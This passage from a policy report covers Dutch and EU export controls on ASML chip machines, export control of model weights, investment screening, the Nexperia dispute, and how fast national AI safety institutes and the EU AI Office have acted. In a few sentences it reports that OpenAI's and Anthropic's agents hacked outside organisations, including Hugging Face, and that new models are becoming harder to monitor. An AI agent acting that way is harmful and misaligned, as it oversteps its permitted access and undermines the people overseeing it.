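The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of 36 nm. Without the water, the aperture is about 0.93, which gives 52 nm. The limit is 45 nm, so only the immersion machine needs a licence.

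The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Features of 36 nm are too coarse for an advanced chip, so factories without EUV print the finest layers in several passes. Small misalignments between the passes ruin chips.

| In force from | What the government controlled | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later |
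| 7 September 2024 | Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| 1 April 2025 | Some measuring and inspection equipment | Tools that find tiny defects on wafers |

On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had also partly revoked an export licence for two of its best immersion models, which cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure.

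ASML's machines contain American parts, which allows US export law to reach machines built in Veldhoven. In October 2023 the United States imposed its own licence requirement on ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines for certain advanced Chinese factories. The US rules make an exception where the Dutch government controls the same machines. The 2024 Dutch measure therefore largely transferred an existing licensing decision to the Dutch government. ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch government expected only nine licence applications at first and five a year after that.

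In November 2025 the EU added the most precise immersion lithography machines to its common export control list. The older ones remain under Dutch control only, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, says the Commission wants to act at EU level so that no state faces such pressure alone. But the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences, so it remains the obvious government to press.

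By late 2026, the US Congress was considering a bill with stricter controls, the MATCH Act. It would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*) and stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold there (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He is working with the Commission, Germany and France against the bill, and the Dutch government may consider countermeasures with the EU if it passes (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December.

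### From a refused licence to a smaller training run

If a government refuses an export licence for EUV machines, a Chinese factory needs more passes to print an advanced chip, so it makes fewer chips a month and discards more of them. If only half as many chips per wafer worked, and each had a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip of the same size, the factory would need six times as many wafers to supply the same computing power. Developers would have to train smaller models, wait longer, or get chips elsewhere. The effect is delayed because a new machine takes a year or more to contribute to a working data centre.

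There is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia makes millions of them a year. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that its problem was access to chips, not money.

It is harder to say how much of this shortage the Dutch caused, because the United States also restricts sales of Nvidia's chips. Chinese buyers also had months of warning before the first Dutch measure took full effect. ASML expected them to account for almost half of its sales in the second half of 2023, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint (2024), and factories can use such machines for many years. The controls also still have gaps, and the MATCH Act's stated aim is to close those that let China buy advanced tools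 from suppliers outside the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of leading American developers, partly by training more efficiently and by renting or smuggling foreign chips. Export controls probably slowed China's chipmakers a good deal and its AI developers less.

ASML argues that a complete ban would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmakers, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine in 2025. It had not yet produced working chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that China was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before 2023, and that a delay of several years is worth having.

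ASML has not suffered much. Quell reports that China will account for about 20% of its sales in 2026. A parliamentary question that the Dutch government answered put the share at 33% in 2025. Demand for AI chips elsewhere still gave the company record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter.

### Controlling the export of model weights

The Netherlands requires licences to export machines used to make AI chips. A government could in principle also control exports of finished AI models, because the EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers software and technology and counts sending them abroad electronically as an export.

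A chatbot's weights would usually fall outside export controls. Neither the common EU list nor the three national lists appear to include the weights of general-purpose models. Unlisted software can still need a licence if its makers specially designed or modified it for a controlled item, such as a missile. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that authorities differ in how strictly they read such criteria, and that software and information in the public domain are generally exempt.

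A French developer that wants to sell the weights of an unpublished model to a company in the Gulf needs no licence today. If French intelligence suspected that the buyer was working for a biological weapons programme, the French authority could inform the developer under Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, and the developer would then have to apply for a licence. France could also put the weights of models above a certain capability on a national list under Article 9. The AI Act would probably not prevent this, because it harmonises the rules for sales within the EU, while the Dual-Use Regulation expressly lets states restrict exports. Export control is one of the few areas where a member state could bind a model developer directly.

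This power would not apply to weights that a developer has already published. It is also unclear whether letting a foreign customer use the model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay in the French data centre. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the EU regulation controls software by destination, so France could not use it to bar foreigners in Paris from a model, whereas the American order on Mythos applied to any foreign person worldwide.

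Enforcement would be difficult too. Customs officers can find a 100-tonne machine, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that export controls work reasonably well when the controlled items are physical and traceable. SIPRI says that authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to control software. A licensing duty would mostly affect developers who intend to obey it, and protection against theft would do more to stop people who don't.

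### Screening who buys AI companies

Investment screening lets a government stop a foreign company from buying an AI developer and thereby acquiring its model and the people who understand it. The EU's 2019 regulation let each member state decide whether to screen, and 14 had no screening mechanism when it entered into force, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI screening regulation*.

Its replacement, Regulation 2026/1386, has been in force since 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. It requires every member state to screen investments in a common minimum set of sectors, including AI, and covers foreign investors who buy through an EU subsidiary, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Governments must notify the Commission and each other of high-risk cases, but each still makes its own decisions. States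 may also screen more than the minimum, according to Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI screening regulation*.

France already screens foreign investment in AI companies. A non-EU investor that wants more than a quarter of the votes in a company such as Mistral needs the economy ministry's approval. The ministry could refuse, or require the buyer to keep the model weights in France and let the state inspect how they are protected. It did not have this power when ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, because French screening doesn't cover a minority stake held by an EU company.

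Governments can block a foreign takeover most effectively before the sale is complete. In November 2022 the German cabinet blocked the sale of Elmos's chip factory in Dortmund to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. Elmos kept running the factory and agreed the following year to sell it to an American company.

### Nexperia: intervening after the sale

When the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, it was much too late to simply refuse the company's sale. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and appliances, not AI processors. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general investment screening law. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take a veto over important company decisions. A chamber of the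 Amsterdam Court of Appeal then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed manager.

China responded within days by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda had to cut production. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks, but the court's measures stayed in force.

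The company has since split into two opposing halves. Much of the news about their dispute comes from Chinese state media and Wingtech's own filings, so the blame they assign deserves caution. According to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), the Dutch side stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese plants, and Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others, according to Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

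The Netherlands kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia's European operations, but this provoked damaging retaliation from China. A government that seized control of an AI company would also have to expect retaliation from the owner's home country. If the owner were American, that could mean losing access to American models.

### Security tools and safety aims

The Dutch government justified its 2024 measure on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to military applications. A safety argument would instead be that fewer organisations, whoever they are, should be able to train very powerful models until someone knows how to control them.

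The two aims sometimes coincide. If Chinese developers have less computing power, fewer companies can train at the frontier, and American developers lose one excuse for rushing. But the controls may also make Beijing less willing to agree on common safety rules. And they do nothing to slow the leading companies, whose chips are made in Taiwan with ASML's machines.

In theory the Netherlands could slow those companies too. The EU's general authorisation, which spares exporters from applying for each sale, covers the United States and Japan but not Taiwan, so EUV machines sold there need a Dutch licence. Refusing those licences would eventually limit every leading AI developer. It would also cut the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and the dispute over the MATCH Act suggests how Washington would react. The Dutch government would struggle to defend a refusal in court, because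 the link between a chip factory and an unsafe model that some customer might train is too remote.

As a more modest benefit, the licensing files show Dutch officials which factories are adding advanced capacity, and where, often a year or more before the chips are made. The government could share this information with its intelligence services, and in general terms with other countries' safety institutes, without refusing any licences.

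## Comparing the speed and effect of national and EU action

The Dutch trade minister announced controls on ASML's chipmaking machines in March 2023, and they took effect that September. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules on models. These two cases are a poor guide to the relative speed of national governments and the EU, because the Dutch controls rested on existing law and mainly affected one company, whereas the AI Act was a new law for 27 countries.

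### How to measure speed and effect

Speed depends on the time from a trigger to a decision and the time from that decision to operation. A trigger is an event or promise after which people could reasonably expect a government to act. Operation begins when a new body starts work or an authority can enforce a new rule.

There are three signs of effect: a public body tested a model, it published a finding, and a developer changed its conduct as a result. The last matters most, because testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the results. It is also the hardest to observe, because developers rarely explain why they changed a safeguard and intelligence services do not publicise their successes. Where "none known" appears in the comparison below, there may therefore have been effects that were not made public.

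### The EU's record

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 24 January 2024 | Commission decides to set up the AI Office |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Experts finish the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | Model developers' duties begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
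| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on models |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |

Enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began 44 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The last 24 of those months were a transition period that legislators had chosen. Counting from the Act's proposal gives 63 months, but this overstates the delay on frontier AI because the first draft had no rules on general-purpose models.

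The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 but came ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

The EU can also act quickly. The Digital Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to law, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposed centralised oversight of AI systems by AI Office*. The legislators had a deadline, because without the amendment the duties for high-risk AI would have applied on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. They were also mostly postponing duties, which is easier to agree on than imposing them. Even so, governments spent part of the time limiting the powers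 the Commission would gain. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a Council draft that added a few restrictions on the Commission and gave it a little less flexibility.

### The AI Office's staff

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. On either count, the British institute, with more than 250 staff, is about six times the size of the unit that evaluates models for the whole EU. The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 recipients, so it had roughly one safety specialist for each.

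The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, but they depend on the EU budget. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites the non-profit Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Meanwhile, the Omnibus has given the Office sole charge of ChatGPT and many other systems.

The Office's hiring problems go beyond money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited for an answer. The Office can hire only EU citizens, whereas the British institute can hire foreigners. The Office is also under pressure to balance its staff's nationalities, although one person interviewed doubted that any firm rule requires this.

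### What the Commission has enforced

On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted detailed procedural rules for evaluating models and enforcing the Act, according to the law firm Sorainen. Its powers began 13 days later. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

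After the August requests, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. However, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)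 noted in October that it is disputed whether the Act applies to internal research.

An investigation would be slow. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of the law's first duties taking effect, but did not fine it until December 2025. At that pace, a case opened against OpenAI now would end in late 2028. The Commission could act sooner by demanding specific safeguards or accepting binding commitments from the company, since neither has to wait for a fine.

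Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four of those months have passed without a public evaluation of a model or an order to a developer.

### The national intervals

France, Germany and the EU all endorsed the Seoul statement on AI safety institutes on 21 May 2024. France announced INESIA 255 days later. Germany decided on DE-AISI 748 days after the statement and opened it 84 days after that.

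Britain already had an institute before the Seoul summit, so its speed cannot be measured from that date. Its government announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. The taskforce's chair started in June, and the taskforce had a team of researchers by early September and became the institute in November.

The AI Office also formally existed before the Seoul summit. After ChatGPT's release, Britain took 5 months to decide on a specialised body, the EU 14, France 26 and Germany 42. By this measure, the EU was faster than France and Germany, the only member states that have founded an institute.

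### Speed and effect compared

The table also includes a different kind of national measure, the Italian data protection authority's 2023 order against ChatGPT. The authority issued the order ten days after a fault exposed some users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. OpenAI later restored the service with an age check and clearer information about how it used personal data.

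| Action | Trigger to decision | Decision to operation | Model tested | Finding published | Developer's conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 5 months from ChatGPT | About 4½ months to a working team | Yes, including before release | Yes, on named models | Yes, by agreement |
| France: INESIA | 26 months from ChatGPT, 8 from Seoul | No clear date | Open and proprietary models, in joint exercises | Mainly on methods | None known |
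| Germany: DE-AISI | 42 months from ChatGPT, 24½ from Seoul | 84 days | None known | None known | None known |
| Italy: order on ChatGPT | 10 days from the data leak | 1 day | No | The order itself | Yes, by compulsion |
| EU: AI Office as a testing body | 14 months from ChatGPT | About 5 months | Open and proprietary models, in joint exercises | With partners | None known |
| EU: AI Act's rules on models | 18 months from ChatGPT | 26 months to enforcement | None known | None | Partly: signatures, documents and answers |

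Germany's time of 84 days is short because its institute opened with staff from two existing agencies, who had started work a few weeks earlier. A government can shorten the time to operation by opening something small. France's institute has no clear starting date because its four members carried on with their existing work.

The last column contains the strongest evidence for the British approach. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described fixing weaknesses in their safeguards that British testers had found. So far, the changes under the AI Act have mostly been paperwork. Developers have signed the code, written documentation and answered letters, and some may have improved their internal procedures to do so. But no company appears to have said publicly that the Act led it to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard.

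### Is national action faster?

National action is faster when an authority already has the legal power and staff to act and there is a clear breach or emergency. The Italian order is one example. Another is the response to the PHP flaws in October 2026, when national agencies took government websites offline within hours. In both cases the government used an existing institution and needed no new law.

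National governments can be as slow as the EU when they have to set up regulators. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were late in naming their AI Act authorities. Germany's law naming its authorities for AI systems took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained its power to enforce the rules on AI models. These delays also slowed the EU, because they helped to justify the Omnibus.

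Counting only the countries that founded institutes also makes national governments look faster than they are. Italy endorsed the Seoul statement too, but it has no institute after more than 30 months, so it is missing from the table. If included, it would rank last. The other 24 member states did not sign individually, and none appears to have founded an institute. A fair average of national speed would have to include all 25 of these countries, not just the two that acted.

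Founding an institute also doesn't mean that a government has funded it. Five months after announcing INESIA, France had not committed any of its budget for evaluating AI models, and in late October 2026 Germany still had no long-term funding plan for its institute. Britain decided quickly and provided the money, which is probably why its results look so different.

Finally, only the Commission can compel a developer to deal with the dangers of a model itself. The Italian order is not an exception, because it enforced data protection law. National governments can therefore act faster to gain knowledge and prepare, but the power to stop a dangerous model lies with the Commission, which is slower.

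### What Mythos changed, and what it did not

Governments' apparent speed in 2026 was partly a response to outside events. Germany's National Security Council decided on an institute 62 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Germany had let 686 days pass between the Seoul statement and that announcement without making such a decision.

The shock of Mythos probably determined the timing of DE-AISI, but the plan already had supporters. Researchers had published a detailed proposal in October 2025, and Germany's early election and change of government that year would have slowed any decision. The case gives little reason to expect Germany to act quickly on a danger that made no headlines.

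Because the same shock hit every institution on the same day, it is a cleaner test of what each could do. The British institute published results that month, while no French or German body is known to have published any. The Commission took 91 days to produce a plan, and ENISA had confirmed access to a successor model after 156 days.

That plan, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that most of the leading bodies that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises support for an EU capacity to evaluate models in 2027, more than a year after Mythos appeared. The Commission also wants to publish a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking skills. It should set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government cuts off that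 access, but it will not bind developers.

Summits have a similar effect to shocks. France announced INESIA ten days before it hosted a summit, and Britain turned its taskforce into an institute at the one it hosted. A summit gives ministers a deadline for announcing something, but it does not make the finance ministry release the money.

The incidents of July 2026, by contrast, show that slow legislation can help in an emergency if it is finished beforehand. Less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Legislators had set that start date two years earlier, so the EU's ability to respond was not a result of the incident. If the incident had happened in July 2025, the Commission could have asked OpenAI for an explanation but could not have fined it for refusing.

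### Who should lead

The basic argument for enforcing the rules at EU level is that frontier developers are few, sell the same models everywhere and can overwhelm a small authority. Christoph notes that central enforcement also avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with uneven staff and zeal. Uuk reports on an open letter from November in which three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call for stronger EU enforcement. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their computing power and test results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties currently rest on self-declarations. They also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

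Two think tanks want Europe to pool more than enforcement. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a "CERN for AI", a joint research institution modelled on the European physics laboratory. It argues that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem that Europe cannot leave to foreign companies or to regulation alone. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) argues for a more unified EU approach to national security and export controls, so that Europe can use the influence of its leading companies and research centres. The Dutch government's search for allies against the MATCH Act supports this argument. The US government also pushes back hard against the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A single member state would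 find such a threat much harder to withstand.

In *Getting frontier access*, written just after Germany's decision, Grimm argues that national institutes are one of the fastest ways for European governments to get access to the best models, because they deal directly with developers and can employ people who understand the technology. Grimm cites the AI Office's slow hiring and rigid pay as a warning. Pralle and colleagues' point that the AI Office does not look at any one country's exposure also supports having strong national institutes.

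Grimm would also reject the independence CFG wants if it meant making governments buy weaker European models. Grimm estimates that $3 billion a year paid to Mistral by three large governments together would equal only 6% of Anthropic's revenue, too little to let European companies catch up. Grimm proposes instead that American developers install their models on isolated computers in Europe, much as Britain controls its nuclear weapons but relies on the United States to maintain the missiles.

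Good relations with a company soon proved not to be enough to secure access to its models. Days after the essay appeared, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and in September it held back new models from the British institute, which Grimm recommends copying. Isolated computers would help, because the US government could not easily switch off a model already installed in Europe, but it could block the export of the next version. Supporters of pooling can fairly say that 27 governments together would bargain better for permission to export it than one.

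Pooling work at EU level can create a new bottleneck. The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed a stronger AI Office in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but only with enough resources and clear safeguards, warning that "One bottleneck should not replace another." So far the AI Office's resources have lagged behind its tasks.

Uuk reports that Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations and promised that the Commission would keep enforcing the Act. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of engagement between the AI Office and the British institute: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Member states could use these levels to divide the work. Their testers could collaborate on methods, coordinate so that two teams do not examine the same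 danger while another goes unexamined, and tell each other about general findings. They would keep a developer's confidential results from the regulator unless the danger is grave.

This is the most convincing of the three positions, because it matches the powers each side has. A second team of testers is also useful, because if only one team examines a model and misses something, nobody will notice.

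Critics of a network can object that its members easily end up waiting for each other to act. The Commission's plan for 2027 shows the risk. The new evaluation capacity is supposed to build on expertise in the member states, but they have little of it, and much of what they have is in two institutes, one without a long-term budget and the other without a published one. The Commission intends its planned secure testing platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, not for checking whether models comply with the Act, so the platform will not make up for this shortage. Participants must also pay their own costs and arrange their own access to models, so an agency without an agreement with a developer will get only limited use from it.
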